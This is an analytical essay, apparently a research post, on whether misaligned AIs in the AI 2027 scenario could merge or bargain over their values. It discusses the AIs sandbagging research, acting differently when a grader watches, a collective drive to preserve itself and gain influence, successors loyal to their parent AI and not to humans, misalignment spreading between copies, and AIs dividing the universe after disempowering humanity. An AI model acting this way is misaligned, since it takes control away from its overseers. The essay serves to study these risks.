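Research on goals is even newer. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to an AI agent. They studied a language model navigating a grid to reach a target square. From the model's internal activity, they could decode a rough map, including the positions of the model and the target, and a plan several moves long. When the model reasoned about its next move, the map became less prominent in that activity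 and the move became more prominent.

The most detailed result comes from Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model a list of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, whose combined output represented the next task. When they took this output from a few words before the model began writing the code, fed it into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was being performed, the answer matched the next task over 90% of the time. They also copied the output from a Python program into a C++ one. In up to 96% of cases the model then carried out the same task in C++, so the output represented the task separately from the code used to carry it out.

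However, these goals were on a list in the prompt, and the model kept referring back to it. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 heads read there, the model switched to a different task about 94% of the time. Agent-4 has no such list of its drives and would have to find them in its weights, where training put them.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried their method on a model that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice, and which had started giving bad advice about other things too. When a user wrote that they had had enough of their husband, the readout suggested drastic action before the model began its reply. The original model's readout was milder. This is closer to reading a misaligned disposition, but they present it as an example, not a measurement, and in chats the readout doesn't always match what the model goes on to write. Even a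 perfect readout of this kind would show what the model was about to do, but merging values also requires knowing what the model would give up to do it.

These results show how far human researchers have got, and Agent-4 is supposed to be much better than they are, so the results are weak evidence that the problem would remain unsolved after a million years of work. They do suggest that identifying a network's current task and identifying its lasting values are different problems, and that researchers have made much more progress on the first.

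### What a rewrite has to preserve

If Agent-4 succeeds in learning to read its whole network, it can start on the rewrite that AI 2027 compares to an engineer tidying spaghetti code. But the engineer knows what the program is for. She can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, and if their outputs differ, she can check the specification or ask the users which one is right. The comparison fits Agent-4's arithmetic well, because sums have correct answers that don't depend on Agent-4.

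It works much less well for drives. If Agent-5 has to behave exactly as Agent-4 would, it will have all the same conflicts, only in readable code. If it may behave differently, Agent-4 has to say which differences are improvements, which is the question it had put off. For example, reading the circuits of the network that ran past the cheese to the corner of the maze could reveal that it was heading for the corner, but not whether that was a bug.

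Still, the reading would give Agent-4 a list of its drives, with what triggers each one and how strong it is. It might find that some are still tied to a purpose, and drop them wherever they no longer serve it. Others would turn out to rest on a false belief. An AI with this list would be much better prepared to negotiate than one that could only guess at its drives from its own behaviour.

The list might still leave out something important. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because it happens to them all the time, but the collective does try to preserve itself and gain influence, for much the same reasons as human organisations. That drive may come from how the copies work together, so Agent-4 could miss it even if it understood every weight in its network, and would have to study its own organisation as well.

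The organisation also changes while it studies itself. The Agent-4 collective goes through about a decade of its own history in two months. Agent-5's century gives it time to finish the research, but also gives the values time to drift. In the AXRP interview, Lifland mentioned an argument that a mind that improves itself gradually can check at every step that it still wants the same things, though he was not sure it applied to this scenario. The check would also be less reassuring for a mind with messy values, because each version would be comparing itself with an earlier one whose values were also unsettled.

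### Fitting the drives together

After the reading, Agent-4 has to make some decisions. In the version Lifland remembered, it makes them by reflection, much as people do in philosophy. *Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives a fuller account of how this could work. Ngo uses the term for the process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The same thing happens to scientific beliefs, as when Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity.

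An agent that simplifies its values still has to match the values it already holds, just as a scientist who simplifies a theory has to match the data. Ngo calls this pull toward existing values "conservatism". Utilitarians put simplicity far ahead of conservatism. They begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, but replace most of them with a concern for total welfare and accept some conclusions that other people find appalling. A milder example of simplifying values is someone who loved winning games as a child and grows up wanting large achievements.

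Ngo suggests that an AI that values curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources might come to see all of these as gaining power over the world. Something close to this happens to Agent-4. Training might produce the change without the AI thinking about it, or the AI might reach it by reasoning and try to have its conclusions trained into its weights. An agent also has a practical reason to merge its values, because a single broader value can settle cases where two separate rules clash and give no answer. People often settle such cases by following whichever feeling is stronger at the time, but that is hard to write into a successor.

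However, the result depends on which values the agent groups together. In one of Ngo's examples, an AI combines obedience with human morality and ends up wanting to do what humans would have wanted in some idealised setting. In another, it combines obedience with appearing trustworthy and ends up wanting high reward. An AI that starts with all three values could end up with either goal, and simplicity and conservatism may not determine which. Whether there is one right answer is a further question.

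Ngo also expects AIs to systematise less than humans do. Human brains have less space and data than artificial networks, so they need simple rules more. And even humans, who systematise their morals, rarely feel any urge to systematise their taste in food. A conservative AI might therefore think about its drives for a century and still have a long, though better organised, list of them. That would help anyone who wants to merge with the AI's current values, but the two sides would have much more to negotiate.

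There is some evidence that reflection changes the values it examines. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared the values that language models express when they answer directly with those they express after reasoning step by step. Reasoning consistently moved them towards self-enhancement (values such as achievement and power) and conservation (values such as security and tradition). Several of the models were old or small, and the values a model expresses need not be the ones that drive it. The shift could also mean that reasoning reveals values that direct answers don't, but Agent-4 would face the same ambiguity. If it thought for a long time and concluded that it had always wanted power, it would need further evidence that the thinking hadn't given it that idea.

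### Why an if-else agent would tidy itself

An agent with if-else goals has a reason to sort itself out even if it has no interest in philosophy. Suppose it spends ten hours in a laboratory and ten hours in front of reviewers. In the laboratory it cares about research, and in review it cares about approval. Each hour can go to one or the other, at these rates:

| | Research per hour | Approval per hour |
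|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1 | 3 |
| Review | 3 | 1 |

The agent gets 10 units of research and 10 of approval if it follows its habits, but 30 of each if it swaps them. Perhaps the reviewers know things that speed up research, and visitors to the laboratory are easy to impress. Kokotajlo describes a person in a similar position, who keeps their activist group separate from their job. They never notice cheap ways for the company to help the cause, or think to ask their activist friends for feedback on an advertising campaign.

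The agent can find the swap systematically by giving research a weight *r* and approval a weight *a*, and using the same weights everywhere. An hour in the laboratory is then worth *r* if it goes to research and 3*a* if it goes to approval, while an hour in review is worth 3*r* or *a*, respectively. The swap is the best plan whenever 3*a* is greater than *r* and 3*r* is greater than *a*, that is, when the ratio of *r* to *a* is between 1:3 and 3:1. Outside that range, the agent would put all its time into one goal and get 40 units of it and none of the other.

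The agent can therefore triple both its results without learning which weighting is its own. The weighting starts to matter when the agent faces a new choice. Suppose two copies of the agent had the same habits and have both made the swap, one with weights of 1:1 and the other with 1:2.5 in favour of approval. Each gets a datacenter in which an hour yields 2 units of research or 1 of approval. The first copy values an hour of research at 2 and an hour of seeking approval at 1, so it only does research. The second values them at 2 and 2.5, so it only seeks approval.

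Even the swap is an improvement only if the agent in the laboratory cares about research wherever it happens. If it cares only about research done there, the swap takes it from 10 units to none. The agent could use interpretability to check whether the circuit behind the drive responds to research in general or only to research in the laboratory. But if the drive never had to distinguish the two, the circuit might contain nothing that settles the question.

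### Why some drives survive

Shortly after AI 2027 came out, a reader raised an objection that applies to all of this. The reader argued that the AI's training data is full of human ethics, including good arguments against killing everyone, and that current models' drives are closely entangled with human values. The reader asked where and why, in the story, the AI loses its concern for humans but keeps its craving for approval. The reader added that killing humanity and then building human-like creatures to provide approval looks almost like a mistake, because an AI that served Agent-4 properly should not do something Agent-4 would regret on reflection.

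Someone from the team said they were very uncertain. In the story, other considerations can override any concern for humans that remains. An AI that counted only total welfare might accept human extinction to speed up its expansion by a tiny fraction. One with a rule against killing might find a loophole, such as treating the deaths as an unforeseen side effect of deploying Agent-5. The team also thought it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care enough to keep almost everyone alive, and the scenario includes a similar footnote.

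The reply explains how an AI could keep some concern for humans and still kill them, but not why the concern would vanish. The appendix on training comes closer, because in it Agent-4 finishes training with no concern for human preferences, before it starts to study itself. If so, training removed the concern, and Agent-4 could reflect only on the values it had left. It would still know all the arguments for sparing humans, as a historian can know a religion without believing it.

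Ngo describes another way for a value to disappear. Suppose an AI has ten values and finds that nine of them fit under one broad value. The tenth makes the whole set much more complicated than it needs to be, so further training may drop it. In a mind that otherwise cares about research and growth, concern for humans could be the value that doesn't fit. But a craving for approval doesn't fit naturally either, and in the story it survives, and the AI satisfies it with a new species that works in offices. Even with a complete list of Agent-4's drives in 2027, DeepCent-2 might not have known which of them it would be merging with.

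## The case for merging first and settling the values later

DeepCent-2 might not have needed to know what its values were. An AI can protect its values before it has worked out what they are, and two AIs could agree to protect each other's values on the same basis. Agent-4 chose this approach, deferral, when it built Agent-5. A merger would extend it to a successor built by two AIs, neither of which has worked out its values.

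### Protecting values that nobody has listed

Parents do something similar when they set up a trust for a small child. They don't know whether she will become a surgeon or a potter, but money, good health and an education help with either, so the trustees can start work straight away. An AI can do the same by pursuing instrumentally convergent goals, which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes as means common to a wide range of ends. Agent-4 will need matter, energy and protection from attack whether it decides that it really loves research, which requires laboratories, or approval, which requires somewhere to house its admirers.

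An AI that expects a very long future loses little by waiting. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote to the scenario that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because starting to colonise space a few years late loses only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach. A few years also gives AIs that run so much faster than humans a great deal of time to think.

But the usual means don't serve every set of values Agent-4 might settle on. Agent-4 might conclude, after its soul-searching, that it cares about humans. A successor that had already killed them for resources would then have acted against the values it was meant to protect. So a successor that defers has reason to avoid steps it can't reverse. Consensus-1 does this to a small extent. Its robots scan the brains of the dead and store the scans for study or revival, and it keeps the genomes of animals and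 plants. An Agent-4 that had come to care about people might not think that was good enough.

The successor must also hold the resources for its predecessor. In the AXRP interview, Lifland mentioned the idea that each new AI might acquire the convergent goals anyway, so its predecessor would need to do little to align it. The host, Daniel Filan, replied that these goals mean different things in different AIs. An Agent-5 with Agent-4's drive for power would want power for itself, and might take it from Agent-4. Lifland agreed that the idea would not work for the story. Agent-4 therefore needs to give Agent-5 a goal that refers specifically to Agent-4.

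### Goals that refer to values without stating them

The goal "make the world safe for Agent-4" specifies a beneficiary but not what the beneficiary wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a simpler example in *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI whose goal is to realise, as far as possible, the values described in a sealed envelope. At first the AI doesn't know what those values are, but it can form hypotheses about them, give each one a probability, and choose actions that do well on average. It also has a reason to learn more about the values, because it can then serve them better.

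An AI with this goal can be a perfectly tidy utility maximiser, however muddled the mind that filled the envelope. That gets round one of the obstacles to merging by weighted sum, which requires complete preferences. Two undecided AIs could build a successor that maximises

W = a·E₁ + b·E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the utilities described in their two envelopes and a and b are the agreed weights. They would have to agree in advance on how to scale numbers they hadn't seen, but the successor could start work before anyone opened the envelopes.

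A parent that hasn't resolved its conflicts has no finished utility function to put in its envelope, though, so it has to put in a description of how to arrive at one. For example, the envelope could refer to whatever the parent would value under some set of ideal conditions. Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, and *Superintelligence* presents it as a response to the fact that "we may not know what we truly want".

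The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred has to consider what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends this to all of humanity. He proposes that an AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together, wherever those wishes agree. The AI should also ask how people would want it to carry out the extrapolation.

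His argument against giving the AI a list of values also applies to Agent-4. Humans have hundreds of drives. If programmers managed to copy ten of them into an AI, it would ignore the others, and people would be horrified when it acted against one of them. For instance, it might keep people safe by taking away their freedom. An AI with messy drives that wrote down only its ten most obvious ones for its successor would run the same risk.

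Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be in trouble:

- Spread means that the result is unpredictable. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out today.
- Muddle means that the wishes contradict each other. Fred would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

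Agent-4's values are very muddled, and it could well be hard to predict what they would become when extrapolated. Where people's future choices are hard to predict, Yudkowsky wants the AI to "leave options open, waiting for our decision" and to be quicker to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake now, but quite a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Yudkowsky later decided that this rule might not belong in the AI's starting procedure, because it could make the procedure too hard to change. The rule still seems sensible for a successor that is only looking after things until its parents decide.

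### Is Agent-5 corrigible?

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that he would characterise Agent-4's design for Agent-5 as corrigibility, an idea he works on himself. A corrigible AI lets whoever is in charge of it correct it, change its goals or switch it off, and helps them do so. Harms finds it interesting that Agent-4 turns to corrigibility straight away, and asks why the humans in the scenario don't put more emphasis on it when they align their own AIs. The humans can't write down everything they value either, so they could use it for the same reason as Agent-4.

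The reading fits the open-ended part of Agent-5's goal, which leaves Agent-4 to decide how it wants to grow. But protecting someone is different from accepting their corrections. A bodyguard who cares only about a client's safety might lock the client indoors. If Agent-4 told Agent-5 to stop gathering power, a corrigible Agent-5 would stop, but one that only wanted Agent-4 to be safe might refuse, since it would have less power to protect Agent-4. The story never includes such an order, so we can't tell which kind of AI Agent-5 is.

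The difference matters more once there are two parents. A corrigible successor needs someone to correct it, and a rule for when one parent tells it to stop and the other tells it to continue. A successor that works from an envelope needs only a saved copy of each parent and a procedure for consulting it. The envelope design would suit Consensus-1 better, because Consensus-1 takes over the chips its makers were running on, so they would no longer be running to correct it.

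Harms expects early general AIs to have "a messy hodgepodge of random desires", and later ones to be closer to true utility maximisers. He thinks superintelligences could probably design a joint successor that divides resources fairly. These expectations are compatible if the successor is closer to a utility maximiser and holds resources for the messier AIs that designed it, which is roughly what deferral proposes.

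### What the parents would have to agree on

Agreeing on weights and units is enough for two AIs that know their utility functions, but AIs that merge first also have to agree on how to find those functions and on what happens in the meantime.

They would have to say which version of each parent counts. Agent-4 was a collective with a shared memory, and it changed quickly. An early snapshot would be safe from later tampering, but it would leave out anything Agent-4 might have learned by growing in the ways it wanted. A later snapshot would include that learning, along with any drift. The choice is even less clear if Agent-5 signs the agreement, because its goal only refers back to Agent-4 and extrapolating Agent-5 would lead to Agent-4 anyway. The Chinese side would have to choose a version too.

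If every AI in a merger counted equally, each would have an incentive to make many copies of itself to gain weight. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, noticed this problem in a related hypothetical case, where an AI combines instructions from many alien AIs. He suggested counting only AIs that had originated independently. In a merger, the parents could treat each line of AIs as one party and fix its weight when they sign.

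The next term is the extrapolation procedure. *Superintelligence 21*, a guide to part of Bostrom's book, summarises a version by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In it, an AI's goal would be whatever a particular simulated person would report as his values if he had a huge amount of computing power and could make copies of himself to help. No one has a digital copy of a person, so Christiano would define him as the simplest system that matches detailed data about a real human. An AI parent would be much easier to consult because it is already a file, and the successor could run the snapshot and ask it.

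It would still have to decide what to tell the snapshot, in what order, and how long to let it think. Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions might lead to different results, each of them best by its own standard, but this doesn't worry him much as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. It could worry two rival AIs more, since one result might be much easier for the other side to satisfy. They would also have to choose between extrapolating each parent alone and letting the two snapshots reflect together. Reflecting together might resolve some conflicts, but it would give the more persuasive parent a chance to win the other over.

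The parents also have to decide who runs the procedure and who may interfere with it. Bostrom suggested keeping his alien AIs in secure compartments from which they could negotiate a joint proposal, and two snapshots could do the same. Yudkowsky would let people stop the procedure but not steer its outcome. Programmers might appoint what he calls a Last Judge, who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The judge couldn't choose a preferred outcome directly, but anyone who could keep saying no and restarting the procedure could steer it indirectly, so Yudkowsky suggests a limit of about three attempts.

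While the procedure runs, each side needs a guaranteed share of the resources. A useful model is AI 2027's other ending, in which the company slows down and DeepCent-2 bargains with Safer-4, an American AI that does serve its human masters. Safer-4 is stronger, so it gets most of the resources in space, and the two design a different Consensus-1 whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty. Safer-4's masters have not yet decided what they want from space, and the committee in charge mostly avoids questions such as whose interests should count and what balancing them would mean. Safer-4 can still bargain for its masters because it only has to assume that more space is better than less.

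Finally, the parents need a default in case the extrapolation produces nothing usable. Yudkowsky says that an attempt to extrapolate humanity's wishes must "fail visibly and safely". When the result is too chaotic, his young AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or shuts down. That works if somebody is there to take over, but after a merger the parents may be gone, so the successor needs instructions it can follow without them. For example, it might split everything according to the reserved shares, or pursue a simpler goal that both parents approved as second best.

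All this is a lot to agree on, but AIs may find it easier if they don't yet know what their final values will be. Yudkowsky imagines advising al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid mistakes. They would ignore advice to adopt his views, so he could instead advise them not to rely entirely on their present beliefs and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. He thinks they would give him the same advice. He suspects that two careful projects could agree that they didn't know whether they had anything to fight over, and not care in the meantime. AIs that have not worked out their values are in much the same position, and might find it easier to agree on a fair procedure now than after learning which side it favoured.

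### What waiting is worth

In the earlier example, suppose agent A is equally likely to turn out research-heavy or approval-heavy. If A and B commit now, they choose Z, which gives 6 to A and 5 to B.

If they wait until A knows its own weights, they still choose Z if A turns out to be research-heavy. If A turns out to be approval-heavy, they choose Y, which gives A 8 and B 4. On average A gets 7 and B gets 4.5, so the total rises from 11 to 11.5. But A gets all of the gain, and B is worse off than if they had committed to Z.

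B would therefore want compensation. Suppose A can give B something else of value, such as extra resources, measured on the same scale. Before A looks, they could agree that A gives B 0.25 whatever they choose, and another 1 if they choose Y.

| Agreement | If A is research-heavy | If A is approval-heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to Z now | A 6, B 5 | A 6, B 5 | A 6, B 5 |
| Wait, no payment | A 6, B 5 | A 8, B 4 | A 7, B 4.5 |
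| Wait, with payments | A 5.75, B 5.25 | A 6.75, B 5.25 | A 6.25, B 5.25 |

With these payments, both expect to do better than under Z. B gets 5.25 whatever A discovers, so it has no reason to influence A's reflection. A has no reason to lie about the result, because a research-heavy A that asked for Y would get 2 instead of 6 and have to pay extra. A has to agree to the payments before it reflects, because an A that already knew it was research-heavy would gain nothing from waiting and would not pay the 0.25.

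Delay could still wipe out the gain. If waiting reduces the value of every plan by the same fraction, it is worthwhile for the pair only if the loss is below about 4%. Without the payments, A would be willing to wait until the loss reached 14%, at B's expense. This is not much of a worry if a few years' delay loses only a tiny fraction of the value, as in the story, but it might be in a close race with a third AI.

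The value of waiting also depends on what the successor does if A's reflection never produces an answer. If it falls back on Z, the pair lose only time. If it does nothing, which is worth 0 to both, even a 5% chance that the reflection fails makes waiting worse than committing to Z now.

### What could go wrong while the successor waits

A successor that promises to consult its parents later may find that they no longer exist, or that they have drifted a long way from the versions that signed the agreement. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has little reason to keep many copies of Agent-4 running, because Agent-5 is cheaper, faster and smarter. Two years later, Consensus-1 takes over Agent-5's chips.

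The best reply is that a snapshot doesn't have to keep running. Copies of a file are easy to store, and each side could guard its own. A successor whose goal depends on what the snapshot would output also has a reason to protect it. But a file of weights would leave out any drives that belong to the collective as a whole. To preserve those drives, the parents would have to save enough to restart the collective and accept that the restarted version might develop differently.

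A more serious worry is that the successor could steer the reflection it is supposed to wait for. If its goal is to follow the letter in the envelope once someone opens it, the easiest way to succeed is to replace the letter with one that requires very little. It could influence Agent-4's reflection more subtly, by choosing which facts to show it and which arguments to put first. B has a motive to help steer A's reflection towards research, because without the payments B gets 5 if A comes out research-heavy and 4 if it comes out approval-heavy.

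The parents can block the crude version by defining the successor's goal as what the snapshot would have concluded under the agreed procedure without interference. Rewriting the actual snapshot would then destroy evidence about the goal without changing the goal.

Yudkowsky went further in a mailing-list post from the same year as his essay. He argued that, if everything works, the extrapolated wishes also determine what the AI's code should be. They are then not an external target for a separate AI to satisfy, and the AI has no interests of its own to steer towards. This is a good reply for an AI with one source of values, but it is weaker for an AI with two parents, because the other parent's wishes also help determine the code and may favour a particular answer.

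The subtle version is harder to prevent, since a parent can't learn more without getting information from somewhere. Yudkowsky thinks an AI would harm people by arguing with them about what they would want, or even by showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. The parents could apply the same rule by sealing the snapshots off and fixing their reading list before signing. They could also use payments like those in the example, which leave B with nothing to gain from either result. Some influence would remain, because the order of the reading list could still affect what the snapshots conclude.

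The two sides may also discover conflicts later that neither could see when they signed. Separate shares prevent many of these, since A can fill its own share with laboratories whatever B does elsewhere, but they don't help if A discovers that it can't bear what B is doing in B's share. Compensation fixed at signing may also turn out badly if both sides are undecided. Suppose B agrees to accept 1 for switching to Y, then finds on reflection that Y is worth 0 to it instead of 4. If A turns out approval-heavy and asks for Y, B gets compensation of 1 in place of a plan worth 5.

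The parents could agree on a rule for choosing plans instead of fixed terms. The successor would take each parent's values from its snapshot, using an agreed procedure, and choose the plan with the highest total. If A weights approval heavily and Y is now worth nothing to B, the total is 8 for Y and 11 for Z, so the successor would keep Z. Because the values would come from the snapshots, neither parent could later exaggerate its dislike of a plan. But the highest total can still leave one parent badly off, and that parent might want to withdraw.

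The treaty in the slowdown ending shows how two AIs could prevent that. The AIs design hardware that can run only the treaty-enforcing AI, whose main purpose takes precedence over any later orders or retraining. Once that AI runs on most of the chips on both sides, a country would have to win a civil war at home before it could attack the other. But a lock this strong would also preserve any mistake in the extrapolation procedure. For this reason, Yudkowsky wanted a starting procedure that took no irreversible steps, and he warned that a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise on removing it. The parents could let the successor change the procedure only when both snapshots, after reflection, want the change. This would allow a mistake that hurt both parents to be corrected, but one that hurt only A would stay unless B agreed to give up its advantage.

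## The case that messy values cannot be extracted, and what AIs could agree on instead

Two AIs could combine their values now or save snapshots to combine later, but either plan requires moving values from one neural network to another. In a long response to AI 2027 on LessWrong, Gatlen doubts that the American and Chinese AIs could do this in any reasonable time. In his view, a model's values are "fused together with its entire architecture", so nobody can simply extract and transplant them. He thinks the two AIs might prefer to fight.

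Gatlen estimates a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values with over 99% accuracy. He labels the figure an intuition and gives no calculation for it. He also adds "whatever that might mean" after the 99%.

### Why values might not come out

An old-fashioned chess program's goals are contained in a short function that scores each position, and a programmer can copy that function into another chess program. Agent-4's craving for approval probably has no such function. It would depend on the circuits that Agent-4 uses to recognise a grader and predict what will please her, which are also used for other things. The craving would not work if someone copied it without those circuits. In AI 2027, Agent-5 also has a significantly different architecture, so it may have no matching circuits.

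1a3orn makes a related argument in *1a3orn's shortform*, a collection of posts and replies on LessWrong. To act in the world, a learning system needs a vast bundle of impulses long before it has the time or ability to reflect on them, so its reflection has to work with whatever impulses are already there. If this is right, there may be no tidy goals underneath these impulses for a better tool to uncover.

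But the 90.1% is about Agent-5, which should be the easy case because Agent-4 gave it one goal and rewrote much of its network as readable code. The objection is much stronger for Agent-4, because someone would still have to extract its drives for the successor to act on them. The story leaves more than a year between Agent-5's arrival in November 2027 and the merger in 2029. That might be enough time if extraction took about a year, but not if it took ten, and Gatlen expects "a very long tail".

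AIs may also be better at this than humans. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that an AI might find another AI's mind easier to interpret because the two might think in the same language. Each generation would also only have to align a slightly more capable successor. These advantages help a single line of AIs more than they help a merger. In AI 2027, Agent-3 already can't understand the internal language of Agent-4, which started as a copy of Agent-3, and DeepCent-2 comes from a different company.

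Gatlen is pessimistic even about a single line of AIs. He gives Agent-4 a 7.4% chance of aligning Agent-5 well enough within a month, and a 21.3% chance of believing that it has. If Agent-4 recognises every real success, it would be wrong about two-thirds of the times it believed it had succeeded. He expects Agent-4 to stall instead, by quietly doing worse research than it could, because it would not want to hand power to a successor it didn't trust.

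### Does the cost explode with size?

To show how bad extraction could get, Gatlen asks the reader to suppose that its difficulty is exponential in the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. Doubling the size of a model could then make the job orders of magnitude slower. He calls this an intuition pump and offers no evidence for it, and a great deal depends on the word "exponential". Suppose that extraction takes an hour for a model with 100 billion parameters:

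| Parameters | Time grows in proportion to size | Time grows with the square of size | Time grows tenfold per extra 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 trillion | 10 hours | 100 hours | about 114,000 years |
| 2 trillion | 20 hours | 400 hours | over a quadrillion years |

The exponential column doesn't fit well with an estimate of "more than a year". Nearly every model in it would take either less than a year or more than a century to read, and only those with about 490 to 690 billion parameters fall in between.

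The work of extracting an AI's values could grow exponentially with its number of drives, but not with its number of parameters, and a bigger network need not have more drives than a small one. If an AI has 30 drives, and every combination of active drives can produce behaviour that the smaller combinations don't predict, someone would have to examine more than a billion combinations. If the drives only affect each other in pairs, there are 435 pairs to check. If-else agents are the worrying case because what they pursue can depend on several circumstances at once, but nobody knows which pattern a system like Agent-4 would follow.

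### Who would be signing?

Extraction also assumes that the AI has lasting values to extract, and 1a3orn doubts that today's models do. According to 1a3orn, they don't seem to like completing tasks in any strategic sense, since they don't try to get people to assign them more. They try to follow the instructions they are given and, with few exceptions, care very weakly about anything else. Another commenter disagrees and cites experiments on o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Slama, Souly and colleagues say in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that nobody has yet rigorously tested whether models have consistent preferences that influence what they do.

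If AIs stay as 1a3orn describes them, an AI told to negotiate a merger will represent whoever gave the instruction. The result would be a deal between OpenBrain and DeepCent, or between their governments, and the AIs' own drives would have little influence on it.

Agent-4 is different because it is one continuous agent with a shared memory. 1a3orn thinks companies have good reasons not to build such an agent. A model that changes from week to week is hard to debug, and teaching a network one skill often makes it worse at another. If a company did build one and ran it for many times longer than it ran in training, its behaviour might drift, and it might become incoherent. It could then agree to a merger and, months later, not know why it had wanted one.

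A reply in the same discussion is that any process that finishes a long, complicated task has to be coherent enough to keep aiming its actions at that task, whatever sort of mind carries it out. 1a3orn largely accepts this, but distinguishes it from the claim that the minds inside the process become more coherent. A firm can finish a bridge even if its engineers keep changing their minds about politics and religion. Similarly, Agent-4 could stick to a research programme for decades without settling what the research is for.

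The copies of an AI might also come to share long-term goals while they work. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how an ambitious goal could spread from copy to copy through shared context, because a copy with the goal benefits from recruiting others. According to the post, this is quite unlikely for current AIs because they are too unreliable. If it happened to Agent-4, its copies would have lasting values to merge, but these would be the values that spread best, and most copies might never have started with them.

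A merger could run into trouble even without drift. 1a3orn mentions recent discussions of models that are ruthless when a grader seems to be watching and much gentler when a person seems to be present. If Agent-4 were like that, the values it brought to the negotiation could depend on whether the negotiation seemed like a test.

### How accurate does a merger have to be?

Even if extraction is slow and unreliable, two AIs can benefit from merging with less than 99% accuracy, as long as they do better than they would by fighting. In Gatlen's example, a war has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control.

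Suppose instead that they build a successor that spends four-fifths of the universe on Agent-5's values and one-fifth on DeepCent-2's. Its copy of each set of values is flawed, so each AI gets only a fraction *f* of what a perfect copy would give it. If complete control is worth 1 and value rises in proportion to resources, Agent-5 gets 0.8*f* from the merger and 0.4 from the war, while DeepCent-2 gets 0.2*f* from the merger and 0.1 from the war. Both do better by merging if *f* is above 0.5. If the war had only a 10% chance of destroying both, and Agent-5 were still four times as likely to win as DeepCent-2, *f* would have to be above 0.9.

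However, *f* measures how much value the copying preserves, and a small mistake can destroy a lot of value. A copy might match 99% of Agent-4's everyday choices and still use the solar system in a way Agent-4 wouldn't want.

DeepCent-2 also has to believe that the copy is good. Gatlen compares it to someone buying a used car. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one won't pay full price for either, so the owners of sound cars may not sell. If DeepCent-2 thinks there is a 40% chance that the cleverer Agent-5 has rigged the successor to give it nothing, it needs *f* above 0.83. If it thinks the chance is 90%, even a promise of the whole universe would be no better for it than the war.

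These thresholds apply when war is the only alternative to merging. If the AIs could get most of the benefit from a simpler agreement, merging would also have to be better than that agreement.

### Dividing the universe

The most obvious simpler agreement is to divide the resources and let each AI do as it likes with its share. As with Safer-4's bargain in the slowdown ending, an AI can agree to this without ranking its drives, and no one else needs to know what they are.

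Veld's scenario uses a division like this. Agent-4 escapes from OpenBrain, forms an alliance with the Chinese AI, here called Deep-2, and bargains with Elara-3, an American AI that serves its makers. Deep-2 gets half of space and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3 gets the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies, along with the Earth, which the other two AIs care little about. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, but they get most of space because Elara-3 hates the death a war would bring and is as averse to risk as the humans it represents.

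None of the three has to produce a utility function. But Agent-4 has to know that it can do without the Earth, and it might later change its mind about that as it reflects on its values.

Some drives would be easy to satisfy with any share of the resources. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post about how developers should treat their AIs, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give it a high score, which would take almost no resources to provide. Agent-4's craving for approval might need only a few planets of admirers.

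Division fails when one party cares about what happens in the other's share. Say A values its own half of the universe at 50, but B fills the other half with something A detests and values at -60. A would then prefer an empty universe. If B would lose only 5 by giving up the practice, A could offer it some extra territory in exchange. But this works only if A knows about its aversion when they make the deal and someone can inspect B's half afterwards.

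Some drives can't be satisfied with a share. AI 2027 lists gaining power among the drives that training reinforces in Agent-4. A share could satisfy that drive if it means having enough power to be safe, but if it means having more power than anyone else, two AIs with the same drive can't both get what they want, however they divide things.

### Drawing lots

Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a kind of Russian roulette. In his example, they sign a contract that deletes either Agent-5 (with 20% probability) or DeepCent-2 (80%) and gives the survivor everything. Agent-5's chance of taking control rises from 40% to 80% and DeepCent-2's from 10% to 20%, because the contract removes the 50% chance that both are destroyed. Nobody has to extract any values, since the winner keeps its own network, including its messy drives.

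A lottery also asks for less self-knowledge than a division in one respect. An AI that accepts a fixed share needs some idea of how much better it is to have more. Here is what DeepCent-2 would get from each option, if complete control is worth 1 and anything without it is worth 0 except a guaranteed share:

| How value rises with resources | War | A fifth of the universe | A 20% chance of everything |
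|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (square root of the share) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| In proportion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
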